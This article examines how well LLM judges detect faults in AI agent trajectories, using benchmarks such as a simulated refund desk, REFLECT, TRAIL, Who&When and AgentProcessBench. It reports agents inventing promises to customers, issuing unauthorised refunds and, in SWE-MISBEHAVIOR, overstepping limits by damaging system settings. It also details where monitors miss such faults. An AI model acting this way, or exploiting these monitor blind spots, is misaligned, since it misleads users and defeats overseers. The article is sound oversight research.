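It runs from −1 to +1, and at 0 the errors make no difference to how often the judge flags a run.

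*trajectory-judge*, by Hadi Mohammadi of Utrecht University, shows how much these two measures can differ. It simulates a support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and tell the customer only what the records support. Of the 400 runs, 100 are clean runs in which a script follows this procedure, and 300 are flawed, with 50 for each of six types of fault.

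In August 2026, Mohammadi tested two judges built on the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. The reply-only judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. The step-checking judge saw the whole trajectory and had instructions to check each step. The table gives recall, then paired discrimination.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
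| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34%, 0 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34%, 0 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74%, 0 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76%, 0 | 100%, +1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100%, +0.66 | 96%, +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50%, +0.16 | 18%, +0.18 |

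The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received identical text for the flawed run and its clean version. It could not detect these faults, yet its recall on them was between 34% and 76%, which shows that recall can look surprisingly good even when detection is impossible. Mohammadi expected zero discrimination between the flawed and clean runs and used these faults as a control with a known answer.

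The clean runs explain the recall figures. The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, including 13 of 17 full-price refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 requests that the script escalated because the return period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. An agent can only skip the eligibility check before a refund, or refund too much, when a refund is due, and this judge flagged most replies in those cases even in clean runs.

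Sorting the faults by their consequences does not solve the problem, because the raw flag rates overstate how well the reply-only judge catches serious errors. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or left the case unresolved, and 45% of the rest. After pairing, these figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05, and both come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The task was also fairly easy. The judge had the written procedure, and every clean run followed the same short script, unlike the runs of a research agent, so the judge only had to notice departures from that script.

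A third judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B and given similar step-checking instructions, had the highest recall in the study, at 99%. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones, and its paired discrimination was −0.01. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the reply-only judge. Flagging almost every run produced a high F1 score because three-quarters of the runs contained a fault.

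### The invented promises

The step-checking judge did worst on the one fault that was visible only in the reply. To create it, Mohammadi added one of four false sentences to the end of a correct reply. The judge flagged the sentence about a €10 voucher all 8 times. It flagged the other three, which promised a replacement, a courier or a cancelled subscription, only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found the agent had followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

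The judge's instructions required the reply to assert only what the records support. In 39 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the reply in its explanation, and in at least 11 it mentioned the false content and accepted it. Showing the judge the records and telling it the rule were therefore not enough to make it check the reply against the records. A program with eight fixed rules, which Mohammadi ran for comparison, missed all 50 promises because none of its rules applied to the reply.

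The reply-only judge's 50 pairs for this fault also show how paired discrimination relates to pair accuracy:

| | Clean run flagged | Clean run passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed copy flagged** | 15 | 10 |
| **Flawed copy passed** | 2 | 23 |

The judge flagged the flawed run in 25 of 50 pairs, a recall of 50%, but in 15 of those 25 it flagged the clean run too. Only the 10 pairs in the top right, where it flagged just the flawed run, are evidence of detection. The 2 in the bottom left, where it flagged just the clean run, count against it. Paired discrimination is therefore (10 − 2)/50 = +0.16. If a flag counts as a low score, the judge's pair accuracy is 10/50 = 20%, its reversal rate is 2/50 = 4%, and the other 76% of pairs are ties. For flags, paired discrimination equals pair accuracy minus the reversal rate.

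### When there is no clean version

A run with a natural error has no matching error-free version, so a researcher can only compare the judge's flags on flawed runs with its flags on other, clean runs. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate on such a set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges that will compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose a judge has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, which gives a J of 0.5. If one agent makes errors in 20% of its runs and another in 10%, the judge will flag 40% and 35% of their runs. The real difference is 10 percentage points, but the measured difference is only 5. In general, the measured difference equals the real difference multiplied by J.

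Unlike accuracy, J does not depend on how many runs contain errors. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, because most responses are clean, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and it is better for comparing models. A team that has to review every flag by hand might still prefer B.

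J compares different runs, so a judge's flagging habits can also look like detection. In the support-desk study, the reply-only judge flagged 76% of the excessive refunds and 33% of all clean runs, which gives a J of 0.43 for a fault the judge could not see. Pairing gives the correct value, zero, because it compares each flawed run with a clean version from the same kind of case. Where pairing is impossible, the clean runs should at least match the flawed ones in task and outcome.

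J can also hide important differences between judges. In the AgentHarm test by Dev and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 missed more violations than Gemini 2.5 Pro but raised fewer false alarms, yet both had a J of 10/16.

### How far the support-desk results carry

Mohammadi's numbers come from one simulated environment and two small models that run on a single workstation. Some of them changed when Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge in October 2026 with the same model weights on a newer version of Ollama, the software that runs the model. The judge's recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero. This supports the case for pairing, but it also means that recall figures may change after a routine software update.

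The planted faults also differed from an agent's own mistakes. When a script refunded too much, its reply still gave the authorised amount, because the edit did not change the reply. When Qwen2.5 14B ran the support desk, every reply about a refund gave the amount it had paid, so an excessive refund made by the agent could be visible in the reply.

Among 60 of these natural runs, the rule-based program and a check of the outcome found 13 with faults, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, but it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. All 7 that it missed ended with a reply that read like a resolution, and none of the planted early stops did. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is a reason not to treat +1.00 as predicting how the judge would perform in use.

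### Finding the step and naming the error

A judge may correctly flag a run but misidentify the fault. The step-checking judge detected 257 of the 300 faults but gave 74 of those 257 (29%) the wrong type. If a detection counts only when the judge also names the correct type, its success rate falls from 86% to 61%.

Some of these mistakes come from overlapping categories. The judge found all 50 requests for an invented product code but called 35 of them a wrong choice of tool. That label is defensible, because such a request does nothing to help the agent. The judge gave only 14 of the 50 early stops the right type, calling 17 an unsupported claim and 11 a skipped check. A team that uses these labels to decide what to repair could work on the wrong part of its agent.

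The same judge was much better at finding the faulty step. For the five fault types other than early stops, it named the exact step in all 209 runs that it flagged. An early stop has no obviously faulty step, since the fault is an action that the agent never took. In Mohammadi's answer key, the correct answer is the last step before the stop. In the October rerun, the judge detected 44 early stops and named that last step in 6 of them. In 18, it named the missing next step, which is just as reasonable but is scored as wrong.

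A localisation score needs clean runs for the same reason that recall does. The Llama judge flagged the run and named the right step for 74% of the faults, slightly more than the step-checking judge's 72%, but it flagged almost everything, including every clean run. Its flags therefore did not help distinguish faulty runs from clean ones, though it could often have located the fault in a run that another method had already shown to be faulty.

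REFLECT records where each edit was made, so researchers can use it to test whether a judge locates the error, but its pair accuracy metric does not require the judge to do so.

### Consistency and correctness

Repeating a test is an easy way to check a judge's consistency because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate the same answer ten times at a setting that allows some randomness. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. When a planted error should lower a rating by only one point, variation of this size can hide the error or produce a correct ranking by luck.

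However, a judge can be consistent without detecting anything, for example by giving every run 4 out of 5. The Judge Reliability Harness, a testing tool that Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation released in March 2026, therefore includes tests where the verdict should change as well as tests where it should not. Most of its tests are of the second kind, and use exact duplicates of a response, paraphrases, longer or shorter versions, or copies with extra spaces and blank lines. In the label-flip test, a language model rewrites the response so that the right verdict changes, and the judge must change its verdict too.

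Dev and colleagues ran these tests on responses from FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that could threaten national security or public safety. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 83% on exact duplicates but only 50% on label flips, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The averages were closer on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, at 68% and 63%.

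These numbers are a rough guide, because the FORTRESS tests used ten original responses. A judge that gets 5 out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 19% to 81%. It is also unclear what the duplicate test measured. Dev and colleagues describe it as comparing a judge's verdicts on identical inputs, but they also say that all the scores measure agreement with the expected label. On a set of student essays, the judges averaged 37.5% on exact duplicates and 60% on paraphrases. That would be strange if the duplicate score reflected only self-agreement, since a judge's verdict should change more often on a paraphrase than on an identical copy.

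*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a much larger study, gives better evidence that a judge can be both consistent and wrong. It tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated tests, where 1 is perfect, but they also had the strongest preference for an answer because of its position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen3-8B chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%. Repeating the same question in the same order would not reveal this bias, because the judge would make the same mistake each time.

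### Cohen's kappa and uneven labels

When researchers have human labels instead of planted errors, they often report how frequently the judge and the human agree. Raw agreement can be high just because most runs are clean. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the experts would agree if each kept the same overall flag rate but flagged runs at random. Suppose experts find errors in 5% of runs, and a judge flags 80% of those runs and 10% of the clean ones. The judge then flags 13.5% of all runs. By chance, both would flag a run 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.7% of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.865 = 82.2% of the time, so chance agreement is 82.9%. The actual agreement is 89.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.39.

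| Judge | Runs with errors | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of flawed and 10% of clean runs | 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Flags 80% of flawed and 10% of clean runs | 5% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Passes every run | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

When 5% of runs contain errors, the judge that passes everything has the highest raw agreement in the table, but its kappa is correctly zero. The useful judge's kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.39, even though its ability has not changed. Kappas from test sets with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

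Raw agreement and kappa can rank results differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automated methods of labelling whether a model's written reasoning was faithful, using several kinds of hint. For one kind of hint, the methods agreed on 82.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.35. For another, they agreed on only 80.8%, but with a higher kappa of 0.42.

Researchers sometimes blame imbalanced labels for more of a judge's low agreement with humans than the imbalance can explain. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file-reading violations, but −0.01 on damage to system settings and −0.02 on excessive resource use. The paper attributes the two low kappas largely to the rarity of those violations, which makes chance agreement very high.

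When violations are rare, even a good judge's kappa can be close to zero, but rarity alone can't make it negative. Kappa is negative only when the judge flags a smaller share of the human-labelled violations than of the other runs. Most likely, there were a few violations and the judge missed them. There are too few cases to estimate the judge's true recall reliably, but the high raw agreement is no evidence that it can detect violations.

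*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside chance-corrected measures, to help separate real disagreement from the effect of lopsided labels. This comparison requires both figures to cover the same items. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. But their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that the human voters called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the further drop to 0.51 probably comes from the ties.

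Kappa was designed to measure agreement between two raters when neither is known to be right. Collot and colleagues argue that it measures the wrong thing when the truth is known, because the aim is then to measure the judge's errors. The truth is known when an error has been planted, provided that the edit worked as intended.

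## How well judges find errors in reasoning

Each of the 14 judges tested on REFLECT scored the clean run higher less than half the time when the other run in the pair had a planted reasoning error. Judges of real agent runs usually must also find the faulty step. Several benchmarks test this, but each uses a different task, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Planted reasoning errors

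In *Time to REFLECT*, each judge read full trajectories and rated them from 1 to 5 on coherence, agreement with the evidence, information density and quality of synthesis. The table gives pair accuracy for six of the judges.

| Judge | Shallow reflection (40 pairs) | Repeated searching (29 pairs) | Omitted or fabricated evidence (71 pairs) | All (140 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.5% | 48.3% | 38.0% | 45.7% |
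| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 41.4% | 33.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.0% | 48.3% | 36.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 19.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, did better than several newer models. Part of its lead may come from having fewer ties.

*Time to REFLECT* describes judges as especially poor at verifying evidence, but its reasoning results support this for only some judges. Evidence errors were the hardest category for five of the nine judges that scored at least 15% overall. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on them than on the other two categories. Most of the gaps are small. GPT-5.4 scored the clean run higher in 24 of 71 evidence pairs and 16 of 40 shallow-reflection pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B's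 gap of almost 20 points is better evidence, though a gap that large in one of nine judges is not very surprising.

These four published edits show what a judge has to compare to notice each kind of error.

| Error | Original step | Edited step | What the judge must compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated searching | After finding results from XENONnT, a dark-matter experiment, the agent searches for a different experiment, PandaX-4T | The agent searches for XENONnT again | The new search and the earlier ones |
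| Shallow reflection | The agent notes that its search on young men's clothing colours was too broad, and plans to look for surveys | The agent restates what it was asked to find | The reflection and the search results |
| Omitted evidence | The agent summarises findings that stimulating housing reduced signs of inflammation in mice | The agent leaves these out and writes that the search mostly returned studies of ageing | The summary and the search results |
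| Fabricated evidence | The agent plans how to explain US marginal tax rates | The plan adds that over 60% of taxpayers get their rate wrong, and credits the Congressional Budget Office | The claim and every source retrieved so far |

A judge can check for repeated searches quickly because earlier searches are short and easy to find in a trajectory. To detect the invented tax statistic, the judge must confirm that none of the retrieved sources contains it. This difference could explain why some judges do worse on evidence errors, but REFLECT does not test that explanation, and there are two other possible explanations in the test's design.

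The rubric rewards specific facts and numbers, so a judge that doesn't check the invented statistic may give the flawed copy a higher score for including it. The edits also change only one step, so a judge of the whole run could reasonably ignore an edit that does little harm, such as when the agent leaves the mouse findings out of its summary but still uses them in its final answer. Separate scores for omission and fabrication would help test whether the rubric's preference for specifics affects the results, because omission removes specific facts and fabrication adds them.

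### Listing every error in a real run

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with software engineering experience mark the errors in 148 agent runs. The agents were answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. The annotators found 841 errors, between five and six per run. The researchers gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more mistakes, but nobody edited the runs. The judge receives the complete log and must list each error with its category and the step where it occurs.

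TRAIL covers much more than reasoning. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of its errors, and it also includes planning faults and software failures such as rate limits. Its overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well judges find reasoning errors. The results by category, published at its launch in May 2025, are more useful. They are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1, for naming the right categories, even if the judge names the wrong step.

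| Error | Results at launch |
|---|---|
| Unsupported statement in the agent's text | 0.14 to 0.59 across all models |
| Drifting from the goal | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.70, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.41, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.31, o3 0.24, others 0.05 or less |
| Poor information retrieval | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 0.50 and 0.53, others below 0.30 |
| Choosing the wrong tool | o3 0.53, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.27, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.26, most others 0.08 or less |
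| Poor coordination of subtasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.47, others 0.08 or less |
| Losing track of earlier information or instructions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.18, nearly all others 0 |

Every model detected some of the unsupported statements, the category closest to REFLECT's fabricated evidence. Errors in which the agent lost context were much harder to detect. In one, the agent prints a tool's entire output although its instructions limit printing to 500 characters. To notice this, a judge must connect the action to an instruction from much earlier in the log. Some categories have very few examples, so their scores are rough.

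The strictest measure, joint accuracy, is the share of a judge's reported errors that have both the right step and the right category. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model when the benchmark launched, scoring 18.3% on the GAIA runs and 5.0% on the SWE-bench runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, May 2026) reports 61.6% on GAIA and 63.8% on SWE-bench for a system in which GPT-5.4 checks individual steps as well as the whole run. When GPT-5.4 read the whole log in one pass, it scored 14.6% and 1.4%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

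Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, an evaluation company, and tested their own system. Joint accuracy may also overstate the improvement, because it does not penalise a judge for errors it misses. The F1 score for categories does, and on GAIA it rose only from 0.434 for the single pass to 0.547 for the full system.

Some of the lowest scores may reflect trouble reporting steps' identifiers rather than poor detection. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.41 for error categories but never correctly identified a step containing an error. TRAIL's annotators found errors in 575 of the 1,987 logged steps, so even random choices would sometimes be right, and a score of exactly zero suggests a reporting problem.

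### Finding the step that caused a failure

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has a narrower focus. It tests whether a judge can identify which agent caused a team of agents to fail, and at which step. It has 126 short runs, averaging about 9 steps, and 58 long ones, averaging about 50. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), all 184 runs are failures by agents built on GPT-4o, so the benchmark can't measure how often a judge finds fault with a run that has no errors.

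The correct step is the earliest one at which a single correction would have saved the run. In notation adapted from Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, this is

t* = min { t : the run fails, but would succeed if step t were corrected }

In one of the short runs, a user asks how much money someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly fails to find the price, a second agent assumes one, and the team gives a wrong answer. The judge should pick the step where the second agent assumed a price, not the earlier failed searches or the later wrong answer. It can't rerun the team to check this, so it has to work out from the log what would have happened otherwise.

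Researchers report two scores. Step accuracy counts only answers that name the exact step where the error occurred. Agent accuracy also counts answers that name the right agent but the wrong one of its steps (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The two scores can differ widely. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the long runs but the right step in only 6.9%.

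Much of this gap arises because a judge has fewer agents than steps to choose from. The long runs have between five and six agents on average, so a random choice of agent would be right about 18% of the time, and a random choice of step about 2%. GPT-4o did three to four times as well as chance on both. A judge could also beat chance on agents by always blaming the one that usually fails. A developer who wants to repair the team still needs to know the step, because an agent may act many times in a run.

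In July 2026, Xia and colleagues improved both scores by having three more model calls review the judge's answer and then training the judge on their criticism. On the short runs, GPT-4o's agent accuracy rose from 52% to 62% and its step accuracy from 12% to 31%. Judging by these percentages, there were only 42 test runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Xia and colleagues suggest that judges often blame an agent late in the run, where an earlier mistake first becomes visible. But the agents most often involved in wrong verdicts were also among those most often at fault, so the judges may partly have been blaming the agents that usually make the mistakes.

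In August 2026, Qi, Yin and colleagues tested newer judges in *TRAJDEBUG*. They used Who&When and 486 failed runs they had labelled themselves. Those 486 runs came from customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and long coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Each judge read the full run and named one step. The table gives step accuracy, and its last row gives the chance of picking the right step at random in a run of average length.

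| Judge | Who&When, short (9 steps) | τ²-bench (29 steps) | Who&When, long (52 steps) | SWE-Bench Pro (120 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 52.5% | 20.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.1% | 48.3% | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 41.5% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Random step | 11.5% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

All four judges did much worse on the two sets with the longest runs, but length can't be the only reason for the differences. Three of the four did better on τ²-bench than on Who&When, whose runs have less than a third as many steps. Label quality may also matter. Three people labelled each of Qi and colleagues' runs, and their agreement on the decisive step had a kappa of 0.91 for τ²-bench but only 0.67 for SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes on the coding runs could therefore be defensible answers.

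A judge can also find a real error and still get no credit. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from existing benchmarks. The annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which counted as the cause of the failure. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. A judge that found every error but picked one at random would be right about one time in eight. Low step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge overlooks errors, since it may have found them but failed to identify which one caused the failure.

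The judges in this comparison all predate mid-2026, so these scores may understate what current judges can do. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* appeared in October 2026 but still used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Labelling every step

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, avoided the problem of choosing one culprit by asking for a verdict on every step. The benchmark has 1,000 runs with 8,509 agent steps, drawn from question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. Unlike Who&When, it includes successful runs. Each step has one of three labels:

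- **+1** if it is correct and advances the task
- **0** if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a result or repeating a failed action without changing the approach

Every step that depends on an error also gets −1 until the agent corrects it. Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, which suggests the influence was modest.

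Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges, counting a model as two judges if they ran it both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows some of them. A judge gets the first error right if it gives its first −1 to the same step as the experts did, or if neither the judge nor the experts find any error.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
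| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 40.2% |

These scores are much higher than those on Who&When, but most of the steps are correct. Based on the published label counts, a judge could get about 63% of the steps right by calling all of them correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored below that baseline, and GPT-5.2 beat it by only 8 points. The first-error score has a similar weakness, because a judge that never reports an error gets credit for every run without one.

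Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B more closely. Both models called too many steps correct and had most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. A repeated search, like the one in the invented Port Ellery run, could be neutral if the new wording was a reasonable attempt, or wrong if the rewording changed nothing that mattered. The models also sometimes penalised a correct step for breaking a rule that didn't exist.

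### Comparing the results

The score that a judge could get without detecting anything differs greatly between these tests.

| Test | What the judge must do | Score without detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | Score the clean run above its flawed copy | 50% with no ties, 5% if 90% of pairs are ties |
| Who&When, agent | Name the agent at fault | About 18% on long runs |
| Who&When, step | Name the decisive step | About 2% on long runs |
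| AgentProcessBench | Label every step | About 63% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, about 20 times what random choice would give. GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.7% on REFLECT, which could be below chance if the model had few ties. Ranking these two scores by size would therefore be misleading, as would ranking either against a score of 81.6% for labelling steps.

Judges should sometimes also be compared with a fixed rule, not just with random choice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a method that always picks a step in the middle of the run. On TRAIL, it picked the correct step in 10% of GAIA runs and 3% of SWE-bench runs. A GPT-4o judge never named the exact step, though it came within two steps of it in 18% of runs.

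The error types that are hardest to detect differ between tests. Evidence errors were the hardest category for several judges in REFLECT, but in TRAIL all the models detected some unsupported statements, and most failed completely to detect lost context. The ranking of judges also differs between tests. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on REFLECT's reasoning errors but did worse in all of Qi and colleagues' tests.

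In several studies, judges did worse when an error could be in more places. In TRAIL, scores fell as the logs got longer. Qi and colleagues found that step accuracy, averaged over seven judges, also fell with length. Part of that drop is expected, because a judge looking for the faulty step in a longer run has more steps to choose from. But accuracy at labelling individual steps, which does not have this problem, was also 4 to 13 points lower on the longest quarter of runs in AgentProcessBench. Longer runs may also involve harder tasks, so length may not be the whole cause. REFLECT's judges did better when asked about one step at a time, which also fits the pattern.

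Judges can assess very long runs when they know what to look for. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 20 research tasks, such as whether the agent had used a code interpreter to add up some figures. GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators on 94% to 99% of the answers, although some runs exceeded 400,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Always answering yes would not explain this agreement, because only about half the answers for one of the three agents were yes. When the same model had to find errors in TRAIL's GAIA runs without a checklist, fewer than 3% of the errors it reported had the right step and category. The contrast suggests that judges have more trouble working out where to look in a long run than reading it, although many of the checklist questions only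 ask whether the agent used a tool, which is much easier to verify than a subtle error of reasoning.

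## How well judges find errors in tool use

REFLECT's judges rank very differently on tool use than on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the clean run higher in 19.3% of the reasoning pairs but in 53.0% of the tool-use pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 45.7% to 27.3%. Unlike in reasoning, ordinary software can catch many of the errors in tool use, because a tool call has a fixed format and often leaves a record in a database. Researchers can therefore compare a judge with a fixed rule as well as with guessing, and several judges do poorly against the rule.

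### Planted tool errors

The table gives pair accuracy from *Time to REFLECT* for nine of its 14 judges. The other five all scored below 4% overall.

| Judge | Wrong tool (11 pairs) | Faulty call or irrelevant result (67 pairs) | Claim the sources do not support (54 pairs) | All (132 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.6% | 59.7% | 46.3% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.8% | 49.3% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
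| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 55.2% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 41.8% | 40.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.4% | 28.4% | 42.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 28.4% | 22.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.4% | 28.4% | 24.1% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3% | 19.4% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.2% | 19.4% | 22.2% | 20.5% |

The best score was 90.9% for wrong tools, 59.7% for faulty calls and irrelevant results, and 51.9% for unsupported claims. Scores may fall across these categories because the judge has progressively more to read. It needs only a single step to find a wrong tool, but everything the tools returned to find an unsupported claim.

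But only five of the nine judges follow this order. GPT-5-mini did best on unsupported claims, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on them than on faulty calls. The wrong-tool scores are also very imprecise. GPT-5.4 was right on 10 of 11 pairs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 59% to almost 100%. Its advantage on wrong tools over the other categories is still unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's advantage depends on 3 of the 11 pairs.

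The middle category includes both faulty calls and irrelevant results, so a judge that only checked the call against the request could get the same score as one that only read the results. BabelJudge has a separate measure for wrong and missing arguments, which would help distinguish these judges, but KC has published results only for text answers.

The judge's instructions may also have lowered the scores. None of the four ratings in REFLECT's published rubric for whole runs covers the choice of tool or the values in a call. The rubric therefore doesn't specify which rating to lower when a search uses the wrong year, and a judge that detects the error may leave all four unchanged.

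### Scoring plans against a program

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a much larger set of tool calls. Released in August, it contains 3,808 synthetic workflows from 15 business areas, such as IT support and energy grids. In each workflow, an agent receives a request and a list of 8 to 19 tools. It must write its whole plan at once, without running anything, and the correct plan uses two to five tools. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions, which differ in how vaguely they describe what the user wants.

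Five models acted as agents, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4. The six main judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. A program also scored every plan from 0 to 1 on four measures, by comparing it with a reference plan:

- **Tool selection** starts at 1 and loses a share for each missing or extra tool: 1 − (missing + extra) / expected, with a minimum of 0.
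- **Parameters** is the average over the agent's calls. A call earns 1 if its argument names match the reference, 0.5 if it only adds extra names, and 0 if it omits a name or uses a tool that is not in the reference.
- **Order** is the share of positions in the reference plan where the agent's plan has the same tool.
- **Coverage** is the share of the expected tools that appear anywhere in the agent's plan.

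The parameter measure covers only argument names, and judges are told not to check the values. An agent that searched for the wrong year's edition of a report would get full marks from both the program and a judge that followed its instructions. AgentJudgeBench therefore can't show whether judges notice wrong values, which make up a large part of REFLECT's tool errors.

The judge rates each measure as 0, 0.5 or 1. If p is the program's score and ℓ is the judge's, then

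alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |p − ℓ|)

where the average covers all four measures and all the plans.

In one example, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The reference plan checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the results. The agent, Llama 3.3 70B, planned the same three calls but put the amount first. The program scored this plan 1 for tools, parameters and coverage, but only 0.33 for order, because only the third call was in its expected position. The judge, QwQ-32B, scored it 1 on all four measures, so its alignment with the program was 83.3%. The judge's order score is defensible because the first two calls don't depend on each other. Verma and colleagues treat the disagreement as a genuine ambiguity in what "correct order" means.

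Alignment fell as the requests became vaguer. Averaged over the agents and the six judges, it went from about 90% on easy requests to 79% on hard ones when the judges had no reference plan, and from 89% to 81% when they had one. Some of the hard requests may have more than one correct plan. When three language models checked 198 of the rewritten requests, all three agreed in only 76.8% of cases that the hard version still called for the same tools.

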